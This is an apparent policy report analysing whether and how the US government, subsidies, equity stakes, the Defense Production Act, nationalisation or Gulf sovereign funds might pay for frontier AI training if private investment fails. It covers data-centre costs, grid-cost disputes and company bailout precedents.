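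This language presents AI as a decisive prize, but the task force has no mandate to build anything. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says it will also review how companies report breaches and how agencies could respond under their existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the task force will not be an AI research laboratory. The administration has not disclosed a budget for it.

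The Super Intelligence Force's early work has concerned supervision. It adopted its charter in mid-October and told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates for carrying out the AI accord at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and committees of their boards will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House announced no funding for this work.

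None of this counts as a government-led project under the workshop's definition, because the government neither decides when training starts and stops nor acquires the models.

### How the United States fares on the five tests

The United States readily funds science at a financial loss. The agencies that pay for Genesis, for example, do not expect a profit. This is little evidence of whether the government would fund frontier training, because private investors still pay for that. As long as expected revenue *R* covers the cost *C* of a run, a government can let companies pay and withhold its own *S*. Low government spending during a boom is therefore only weak evidence of what Washington would do in a crash. The research budget is better evidence, because companies tend to underinvest in basic research whose benefits spread to everyone. That gave the government a clear reason to pay, but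 it provided a fifth of what its own commission had recommended.

No one knows whether the United States would keep funding frontier AI after losses, and the closest precedent is discouraging. From 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing programme, partly in response to a Japanese project to build intelligent machines. When the results disappointed, new managers cut the AI work sharply in the late 1980s. The rivalry with Japan continued, but they no longer believed this research would win it.

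The United States is the funder best able to raise cash, because it can borrow in a crash. Its weakness is that many people can stop a payment. Both chambers of Congress must approve the money, usually every year, and most spending bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Even then, the White House may try to withhold the money through a "pocket rescission", in which it asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the financial year that they expire before Congress has acted. The Commission's multiyear contracts would protect a laboratory from some of these obstacles. Without them, a company would be taking a large risk if it ordered $10 billion of chips on the basis of one year's budget.

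The November 2026 elections have added to the uncertainty. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Akin expects their spending leaders to insist on limits to pocket rescissions. Such limits would make any money Congress approved more dependable. But the new majority will also want to revisit spending levels, and it must still reach a deal with a Republican president.

Very little of the money pays for frontier training. Most of Genesis supports scientists who use AI, and the Pentagon's contracts give the laboratories a small amount of ordinary revenue. This could change early in 2027. The task force's report is due in February, and if the stopgap runs to late March, the new Congress will have the report when it decides the rest of the year's budget.

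## Subsidy through energy, land, permits and taxes

Congress has approved little money for frontier AI, but governments can make computing cheaper without an AI budget. They can lease land, speed up permits, lend to power plants, waive taxes, or let utilities charge other customers for new power lines. How much this helps depends on which of a data centre's costs it reduces.

### What a gigawatt of computing costs

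Epoch AI models a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of buildings and chips spread over their useful lives. A rough split goes as follows:

1. The equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, so the site draws about 809 megawatts. Over a year it uses 7.1 million megawatt-hours, which cost $591 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.
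2. The building costs about $10 billion, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* Epoch AI's model charges 13 percent of a building's price each year, which makes $1.3 billion.
3. The remaining $6.6 billion is mostly chips, servers and network equipment, with small amounts for maintenance, staff and the like.

| Billions of dollars a year | Normal power price | Half the power price |
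|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, network and minor items | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Building | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Power | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 8.5 | 8.2 |

Halving the power price lowers the total by 3.5 percent. A discount of 4.5 percent on the chips would save as much.

Subsidized power matters more where electricity is expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate for newer chips by the manufacturer Foxconn, which puts electricity at $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt and hardware depreciation at six times that. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* calculates the same electricity bill at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. On Foxconn's figures, halving the power price would save about 7 percent of the two costs combined and free electricity would save 14 percent, so a project without customers would still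 lose most of its money.

Cheaper construction can help more than cheaper power. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center building costs $4 billion in the United States and $2.4 billion in China, where some local governments also discount electricity. The difference comes to about $208 million a year, or 6 percent of the annual cost of owning and running an American site of that size.

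### Tax breaks on equipment

Chips are the largest cost, so waiving the sales tax on them can be worth more than halving the power price. Most American states charge no sales tax on data-centre equipment, and Epoch AI's total therefore excludes it. A 6 percent tax, the rate in northern Virginia, would add as much as $0.4 billion a year to the cost in the example. Virginia's exemption saved data-centre companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year, and the state's other taxpayers bear that cost through higher taxes or poorer services.

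Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that Cornell University researchers estimate each dollar of such incentives produced $2 of income for workers in Virginia and $180 in California. Even where workers gain more than a dollar for each dollar of incentives, the treasury may lose money because it collects only a small part of their income in tax.

The federal government also lets companies deduct the full price of new equipment from taxable profit in the year they start using it. Congress made this permanent in July 2025. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips and pays tax at 21 percent. An immediate deduction saves it $2.1 billion in tax this year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year, and those savings would together be worth about $1.88 billion today at a discount rate of 6 percent.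 The gain from deducting everything at once is about $225 million, or 2 percent of the price of the chips.

The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, put the loss of federal revenue at about $363 billion over ten years. That figure covers most kinds of business equipment, and AI accounts for only part of it.

### Land, permits and loans

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and new power plants. Private developers would pay for the construction, and the public would give up other uses of the land. Even if a site covered 1,000 acres worth $250,000 each, free land would save the developer $250 million, less than 1 percent of the $30 billion that Asterisk estimates for the buildings and chips of a one-gigawatt data centre. Existing power lines and a single federal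 landlord are probably more valuable to a developer.

President Trump's permitting order of the same month covers data-centre projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts. It directs agencies to exempt more of them from lengthy environmental reviews. This saves developers time but can expose people living nearby to pollution that a review would have prevented. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the first Colossus. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods then rose sharply. A bill described by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, would go further by exempting off-grid data centres from federal regulation.

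The Energy Department also lends money for power plants. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to the utility company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. If the loan's interest rate is two percentage points lower than a private lender's, it saves Constellation $20 million a year. Taxpayers bear the risk of default. But Constellation had announced the restart more than a year before it received the loan, so the loan mainly made an existing project cheaper.

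In November 2025 the British government promised data centres in its "AI Growth Zones" a discount on power of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland from April 2027. It estimated that a 500-megawatt site would save up to £80 million a year. At that rate a one-gigawatt site would save up to about $210 million, or 2.5 percent of the American site's yearly cost. The government expects the discount to pay for itself, because the grid often cannot carry Scottish wind power south and customers then pay wind farms to switch off, whereas data centres in Scotland could use that power. If this saves less than the discount costs, customers or taxpayers will have to cover the difference.

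### The value of an earlier connection

A quick grid connection can be worth far more than cheap electricity. Suppose the one-gigawatt site would bring in $12 billion a year in revenue and make $3.5 billion in profit. A developer who opens a year late loses that profit, which is as much as half-price electricity would save in almost twelve years. If the building is finished and the chips have already arrived, the year's delay costs about $7.9 billion in idle assets.

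This explains why developers build their own gas plants. Ostrovsky notes that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days this way. It also explains why a state can offer valuable help just by changing its rules. If data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent, all at times of peak demand, the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. Idling for 0.25 percent of the year would cost the site in the example about $21 million. Ostrovsky adds that the technical problems are significant, since data centres would otherwise already be doing this.

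Speed is valuable only to a project that makes money. If the site took in $6 billion a year, it would lose $2.5 billion a year, and connecting it earlier would make the losses start sooner.

### Grid costs on other customers' bills

Utilities often divide the cost of new power lines according to past consumption. A planned data centre has no past consumption, so existing customers pay for much of the equipment it will need. Cornell researchers studied four major American grids and found that data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 but paid only $3.12 billion, while other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. The share of rural households that spend more than 6 percent of their income on energy rose 76 percent more than the urban share.

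However, data centres explain only part of the problem. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* also reports that households caused just under $3.5 billion of the costs but were billed more than $16 billion, an overpayment of about $12.5 billion. Even if households covered the data centres' entire shortfall, that would explain only about two-fifths of the overpayment, so other businesses must have underpaid too.

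The fiercest dispute concerns PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. Through its auctions, customers pay power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27 (Sherman (2026), in *Data centers and your electric bills*). PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the charges in the July 2026 auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion in the last four auctions (Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

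In *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, Phillips advises caution with the $6.3 billion figure because it was preliminary and because the auction total of $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay. Customers with hedged supply, for example, do not pay the auction price. Not all of the $6.3 billion is a subsidy to data centres, since they also pay the higher price and the money goes to the owners of power plants.

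Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM instead. They rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in the original cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Ostrovsky points out that electricity prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average from 2020 to 2025.

A large new customer can raise or lower other people's bills, so both sides can be right. Analysts at the consultancy Brattle modelled one such customer under dozens of conditions, and explain in Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* that other customers' rates fell by up to 6 percent or rose by up to 9 percent. Rates fall when the grid has spare capacity and the new customer helps pay for it, but rise when the utility must build more, especially if the customer never arrives. Alabama Power plans to cut its rates by $160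 million in 2027, or about $100 per customer, and credits data centres for most of the cut, according to the advocacy newsletter Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*.

### Resistance in Texas and elsewhere

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits. Permitting had resumed by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause on connections. The audit reports are due on 10 December.

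The pause affects fewer real projects than the size of the queue suggests. In August the queue held more than 1,800 projects totalling over 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the projects were data centres. By September ERCOT had placed only 204 projects, with 66.4 gigawatts, in its top category. But the pause delays good projects as well as speculative ones, and a year's delay would cost a good project more than any electricity discount could save it.

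FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that Abbott also wants the next legislature to "eliminate any financial incentives for data centers". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China wins AI companies government support and protects them from regulation, but such talk had little influence in Texas.

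In November, consumer advocates from several states and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from its demand forecast. They warned that the auction could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Pennsylvania's consumer advocate has filed a complaint to make the utility PPL turn its promises to protect households into binding rules. The governor wants to join the case, and no Pennsylvania governor has joined a utility proceeding in at least 15 years (Times Leader, *Pa. consumer advocate files complaint aimed at forcing data centers to pay*).

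Local opposition has stopped projects. thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026) counts at least 25 cancellations in the United States in 2025, four times as many as the year before. Google gave up a large site in Indianapolis in September 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Unifying Issue*.

The US House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would make states consider charging large data centres the full cost of serving them, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026) reports that by March utilities in 36 states had proposed or introduced 77 special tariffs for large customers. In Ohio, new data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for up to 12 years for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

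### Support after a private failure

Most of this support would shrink as soon as private investment did. A company that buys no chips gains nothing from a sales-tax exemption, and one without taxable profit cannot use an immediate deduction that year. The laws would remain in force without the yearly vote that Genesis funding requires, but few companies would use them.

In the example, half-price power saves $0.3 billion a year, the sales-tax exemption $0.4 billion, and immediate deduction roughly $0.15 billion. The state therefore gives up a sum *S* of $0.85 billion, just under 10 percent of the $8.9 billion that the site would cost with sales tax. That can cover a slight shortfall in a site's revenue. But if price competition cut revenue from $12 billion to $6 billion, the site would still lose about $2 billion a year. And if the cost of a training run grows 2.5-fold a year, a 10 percent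 saving covers about six weeks of growth.

Cheap power would mainly help existing data centres, because their owners could afford to keep them running at lower rents, but it would not lead anyone to buy the next cluster.

Power plants and lines last for decades, so a strategic funder could use them after a crash, but somebody would have to pay for them in the meantime. PJM wants to buy 6,831 megawatts of capacity on fixed 15-year terms, and Phillips reports that PJM's latest proposal divides the cost according to the growth of large customers. If those customers fail, households and other businesses may have to pay their share. Ohio's minimum payments protect households better, but only while the data-centre company is solvent or has put up enough collateral. The minimum payments also add a cost that a company already short of revenue cannot cut.

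## Government stakes, guarantees and nationalisation of AI companies

Tax breaks and cheap power do little for a laboratory that has run out of money. To keep it training models, a government has to supply cash or persuade somebody else to. The US government has five ways to do this, or it can let creditors sell the laboratory's remaining assets.

| Measure | Public cost | Law | Would larger runs follow? |
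|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee debt | Small at first, large after a default | Congress must fund the expected loss | Yes, while customers still pay |
| Buy shares | The purchase price | Approved funds or a new law | Yes, if the company issues new shares for cash |
| Become the main customer | The contract price | Appropriations, ideally for several years | Only if the contract orders a new model |
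| Compel work | The price of the goods | Defense Production Act | Rarely, without extra money |
| Take the company over | Compensation, then all losses | A new law if the owners object | Only if the state wants them |
| Let creditors sell | Nothing directly | Existing bankruptcy law | Only if the buyer wants them |

### OpenAI's request for a backstop

OpenAI came close to asking for a guarantee in the autumn of 2025. In a letter of 27 October, it asked the White House science office to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centres need. On 5 November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the government could provide a "backstop", meaning a loan guarantee. The interviewer asked whether she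 meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, and she replied "Exactly", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026).

Friar backed away from the remark the same evening, saying that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He still wanted the tax credit, which he called "super different" from a loan guarantee to his company (Business Day, 2025). Officials told reporters that a backstop was not under consideration, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, promised that there would be no federal bailout of AI.

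Warren noted that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but had not ruled out loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from partners, who had borrowed almost $100 billion to build for it, so a guarantee for those partners would lower its costs too.

In a passage that Dataconomy (2025) quotes more fully, Friar had pointed out that a guarantee both lowers the cost of borrowing and raises the share of a project's price that lenders will cover. If lenders will finance 60 percent of a cluster, a developer with $4 billion of its own can build one worth $10 billion. If a guarantee persuades them to finance 90 percent, the same $4 billion is enough for a $40 billion cluster. At the recent rate of cost growth, a budget four times as large covers about a year and a half of scaling.

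The government, however, has now guaranteed $36 billion of the developer's debt. If the developer defaults before repaying anything and the cluster sells for half its original $40 billion price, taxpayers lose $16 billion. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress must fund the expected loss in advance. With a one-in-four chance of such a default, that would be $4 billion, ignoring fees and interest. If officials underestimate the risk, the budget will understate the guarantee's cost.

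Loan guarantees work best when capital markets have closed but customers are still paying, because the developer can repay the loan later. If price competition or weak demand has destroyed the developer's revenue, it will probably default, and the guarantee will in effect be a grant that the government pays a few years later.

### From Intel to OpenAI

The Trump administration has been more willing to own shares than to guarantee loans. In August 2025 it acquired about 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. It paid with grant money that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over.

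The investment did very well. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the stake's value at $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion in late October 2026. Trump had said in May that he "should have asked for more" and that the government could sell its shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026). He seemed to regard the stake as a bargain, which is little evidence of whether he would pay to cover a company's losses.

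Mint counts 43 federal deals involving shares, or rights to acquire them, since Trump returned to office. They include deals with nine quantum-computing companies and many mining and metals firms. Some rest on legal authority that no court has tested. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, puts the total at around $30 billion, which is as much cash as OpenAI expects to burn in eight months.

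OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested to the administration that AI companies donate shares to start a public fund, according to a person cited in the Miami Herald. In June 2026 Trump said that public ownership "would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that industry supporters had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the leading companies to pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares.

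In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had floated a 5 percent government stake in the company in talks with officials. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation. The talks were at an early stage and could extend to other developers, and a deal might require an act of Congress. Anthropic apparently took no part. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a source told Reuters the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration, and that both sides denied such talks.

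Trump returned to the subject in an interview that TIME published on 1 October. He ruled out nationalising the laboratories, but when asked whether the government might take shares in them, as it did with Intel, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No agreement has followed.

Even if OpenAI donated 5 percent of its shares, it would receive no money for its next training run, because the donation would only transfer ownership from its shareholders to the public. If the government instead bought new shares for $42.6 billion, the money would cover about eleven months of OpenAI's cash burn. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions a year "a bailout in a blazer", but that description fits only if the government pays for the stake.

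A donated stake might still make a later rescue more likely. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a government with shares in AI companies has a financial reason to help them grow. But that reason is weakest when the companies most need help. If OpenAI lost four-fifths of its March value, a 5 percent stake would be worth $8.5 billion, and no investor would spend $45 billion a year to protect it. Politicians might spend the money anyway to avoid having to explain the public fund's collapse to voters.

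If the government bought new shares after such a fall, this would soon lead to nationalisation. OpenAI would be worth about $170 billion before the investment, so $45 billion would buy 21 percent of it. Another $45 billion purchase a year later at the same valuation would bring the government's stake to 37 percent, and a third would bring it to just over half.

### Orders and the Defense Production Act

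As a laboratory's main customer, the government would at least get something for its money, but the effect on scaling would depend on what it ordered. Buying more answers from existing models would keep data centres busy without paying for a better model. The government could also order a model that does not exist yet. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, which was still in trials. A similar contract could pay for a new model once it had passed agreed tests. The laboratory would have to borrow until then, but lenders would know that a solvent buyer had agreed to pay if the model passed.

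Priority orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950 are of limited use for getting a company to carry out a larger training run. Federal rules allow a company to refuse an order if the government will not meet the company's usual payment terms, or if the order is for a product or service the company does not supply. A laboratory that sells access to models could argue that training a model to order is not one of its services, and it might also be unable to afford the chips.

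Another part of the Act permits loans, guarantees, grants and purchases that expand production for national defence. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Warren says that OpenAI asked the administration to use these powers. But Congress has to supply the money, and the Act's fund can carry over at most $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next, enough to last OpenAI about six days.

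The legal definition of national defence may be a smaller obstacle than the lack of money. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition to subsidise industries they favour. If that is right, a president who wanted to support AI could probably do the same.

The Act could also reduce how much money developers need. Section 708 protects competitors from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate under an agreement the president has initiated. The attorney general must first find that the agreement serves a national-defence objective and that no less restrictive approach would achieve it. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, Trump has used this provision twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. If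 four laboratories shared one training run under such an agreement, each would pay a quarter of the cost, which would extend scaling by the same amount as the fourfold loan in the earlier example. They would also have to share the resulting model, so a founder who wants to win the race alone would be reluctant to join.

### Takeover, bankruptcy and sale

A US president cannot seize an AI laboratory on their own authority. When Harry Truman tried to take over the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation for private property. Buying Anthropic at the $2 trillion valuation of its stock-market debut would cost more than a quarter of a year's federal spending. The shares would be cheap after a collapse, but the government would take on the company's losses and long-term computing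 contracts.

A court can allow a bankrupt AI company to abandon many of its leases and supply agreements, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside other creditors. A government that waited until then could buy the company's models, software and equipment without paying the rents agreed during the boom.

In 2009 the US government put about $50 billion into rescuing General Motors, using a fund that Congress had created for the banks. No comparable fund exists for AI. A new company, 61 percent owned by the government, bought the viable parts of the old one 40 days after the bankruptcy filing. The Treasury eventually lost about $11 billion. General Motors shrank under public ownership, closing factories and giving up brands such as Pontiac and Saturn, because the government wanted a smaller company that could survive without its support.

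If an AI laboratory fails and the government stays out, creditors will sell whatever they can. That may be little, because cloud companies own most of the laboratory's chips and its researchers are free to leave. Microsoft already has rights to OpenAI's models and a stake of roughly 27 percent, so it could keep some of the models in use even if OpenAI closed. The government could block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds. A domestic buyer would face the same poor returns that ruined the laboratory, and would have little reason to train a larger model unless it was a strategic funder.

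### A public laboratory that trains less

The most developed proposal for taking over a failed laboratory is *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026 by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They argue that AI can be a bad investment and still be useful to society. Frontier models lose their value within months, and competition, partly from free open models, keeps prices low. But usage keeps growing, so many people would miss the products if the companies disappeared.

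They would therefore split each failed company in two. Its research side would become a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and its computing side would be run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Kim, in *AI’s power boom needs a public safeguard*, draws a similar lesson from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that grew out of a wartime dam project.

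Schneier and Sanders want a government rescue to end the AI race, whereas many people who expect a rescue assume it would keep the race going. They reject the pursuit of AGI, blame ever larger training runs on the need to impress investors, and would limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. If such limits halved what Anthropic spends on computing for training, research and internal use, its total computing bill would fall by about a third. In the terms used earlier, the state would pay *S* to keep existing services running, but nothing extra for the next generation of models.

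The proposal depends on a market failure that has not happened. Three months after the essay appeared, Anthropic's shares sold above their expected price range (Goble, *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*). Pay is another difficulty. Schneier and Sanders want salaries in line with the civil service, whose general pay scale ends just below $200,000. Leading AI researchers earn many times that, and many would leave for private companies that could still pay them. Schneier and Sanders accept that loss, but a government that wanted to stay at the frontier would probably need to keep those researchers.

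Some readers of the essay objected that somebody would buy a failed AI company's assets without any public money. Another reader expected foreign buyers to step in if Americans did not. The possibility of a foreign purchase is a better security argument for a rescue than any in the essay, although blocking the sale would be cheaper.

Others want to nationalise the companies while they are still thriving. In late October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs. A takeover on those grounds would cost the full market price, and it would be meant to restrain the technology. Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes such calls and treats them as a recurring reaction to new technologies. Both sides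 are arguing about who should control AI. Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government project is the exception, because he wants public control in order to build more powerful models sooner than China.

### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a government may never need to own an AI laboratory to direct it. They expect the US government to gain control gradually through many separate policies, and to add stronger ones as AI becomes more important to national security.

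Much of what has happened since fits this description. In January 2024 the Biden administration was already using the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic, which had refused to lift its restrictions on military use of its models. In June an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models within days. The government has also taken a share of the revenue from some of Nvidia's chip sales, and it holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto plant closures. Trump rejects new AI regulation, but he told TIME that the Justice Department and the FBI were his guardrail.

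The clearest example of informal pressure came in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned eleven days later. Trump called in to a board meeting to press for his return. The Washington Post reported that senior defence officials had considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* explains that the Act does not let a president choose a chief executive, but that large military orders could have reduced Nvidia's profits. A Pentagon official denied that such discussions took place, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bericht*.

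These powers cost the Treasury almost nothing, so growing government control is poor evidence of a coming rescue. If officials can already block a release, inspect safety tests and influence who runs a company, they gain less by buying it. Some of these powers also make private money harder to raise, because investors will pay less for shares in a company if they know that one order can block its best products.

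### Too important to fail

Warren fears that the government will have to pay. By January 2026 OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If it stopped paying, partners such as Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave might be unable to repay their lenders, and the losses could spread. She suspects OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have "no choice but to step in with public funds".

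The journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology companies are not comparable to banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. There is good reason to distinguish them. When a bank fails, depositors at other banks may rush to withdraw their money, and businesses may be unable to pay their staff. An AI laboratory has no depositors, and most of its customers could switch to a rival's model.

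Albergotti's argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. The planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta exceeds 2 percent of American GDP, so a sudden halt to it could cause a recession even if every laboratory survived. But the government could fight that recession without financing a training run. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to offer emergency loans through programmes open to many borrowers, so it could not rescue OpenAI alone as it once rescued the insurer AIG.

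Huang's return suggests that the White House already regards at least one AI company as vital to the economy. Trump and Vice President JD Vance saw him as uniquely able to calm the financial markets, according to people cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. Trump and Vance acted within days, but Nvidia is highly profitable and did not need money.

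The denials of November 2025 are not much more informative, since officials can change their minds quickly in a crisis. In September 2008 the American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. The next day they agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, in return for almost 80 percent of the company, to protect the banks that AIG owed money to. AIG then spent years selling businesses to repay the government. If Washington rescued an AI laboratory to protect its lenders, the laboratory would probably face the same pressure to shrink, and its next training run would be one of the easiest expenses to cut.

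## Gulf sovereign wealth funds

A laboratory that could not raise money from private investors or Washington might turn to the Persian Gulf. The largest state funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hold about $5 trillion, and several already own shares in American AI companies. OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 is less than 1 percent of that sum. The Gulf states could therefore cover one laboratory's cash burn for years, but so far they have invested much as other shareholders do.

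### The funds and their rulers

Abu Dhabi, the wealthiest of the UAE's seven emirates, owns Mubadala, a $385 billion fund with large holdings in technology. In 2024 Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX to invest in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42. Saudi Arabia's fund is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), headed by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The PIF's AI company, HUMAIN, builds data centres and has released an Arabic language model derived from a Chinese one. Qatar's fund is the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and Kuwait's is the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA).

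According to Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, no parliament oversees the Saudi, Qatari or Abu Dhabi funds, and their independence is largely nominal. In Abu Dhabi, the same few brothers run both security policy and the funds. The governor of Qatar's central bank has headed the QIA since 2023, and Roll finds no direct link between its current board and the country's foreign-policy leadership. The KIA is the most conventional of the five and mainly holds a portfolio of foreign investments.

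| Fund | Assets | AI plans | Reported investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | $49 billion in its first fund | Partner in Stargate, up to $500 billion of US data centres | No published total |
| Mubadala | $385 billion | Founding partner of MGX | $12.9 billion in AI and digitalisation in 2025 |
| PIF | $905 billion | HUMAIN's data centres | $3 billion in xAI, through HUMAIN |
| QIA | Over $500 billion | $20 billion infrastructure venture with Brookfield | $4 billion in AI and digitalisation in 2025 |
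| KIA | $1,002 billion | Partner in AI infrastructure funds | $3 billion in AI over five years |

### Promises and payments

Gulf investment pledges are much larger than actual spending. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in AI, chips, energy and manufacturing in the United States over ten years, which would average $140 billion a year from one country. The seven most active Gulf funds together spent $119 billion across all industries worldwide in 2025, according to Global SWF (2026), a firm that tracks state-owned investors.

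That $119 billion was 43 percent of all the money state-owned investors put into deals that year. Some press accounts wrongly apply the 43 percent to AI. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* puts the worldwide total for AI and digitalisation in 2025 at $66 billion, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala, $6 billion from the KIA and $4 billion from the QIA. Together, these three funds account for about 35 percent of that total.

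Even these figures are doubtful. The Times Kuwait, citing the same Global SWF report, says the KIA invested its $6 billion over five years and lists it as digital investment, separate from another $3 billion for AI. The $66 billion may therefore include money from earlier years. Global SWF's own summary gives a total of $21 billion over six years for state-owned investors' spending on AI itself, which would cover less than six months of OpenAI's cash burn. It is unclear whether this total includes MGX.

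MGX has not published what it paid for its Anthropic shares, but its profit gives a rough idea. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close of the first day's trading. The estimate runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion in the February 2026 funding round that MGX co-led, $965 billion in May and about $2 trillion at the listing.
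2. Ignoring the new shares that Anthropic issued in between, a dollar from February had grown to about $5.30 and a dollar from May to about $2.10.
3. To gain $20 billion, MGX would have had to invest about $4.7 billion at the February price or $18.6 billion at the May price.

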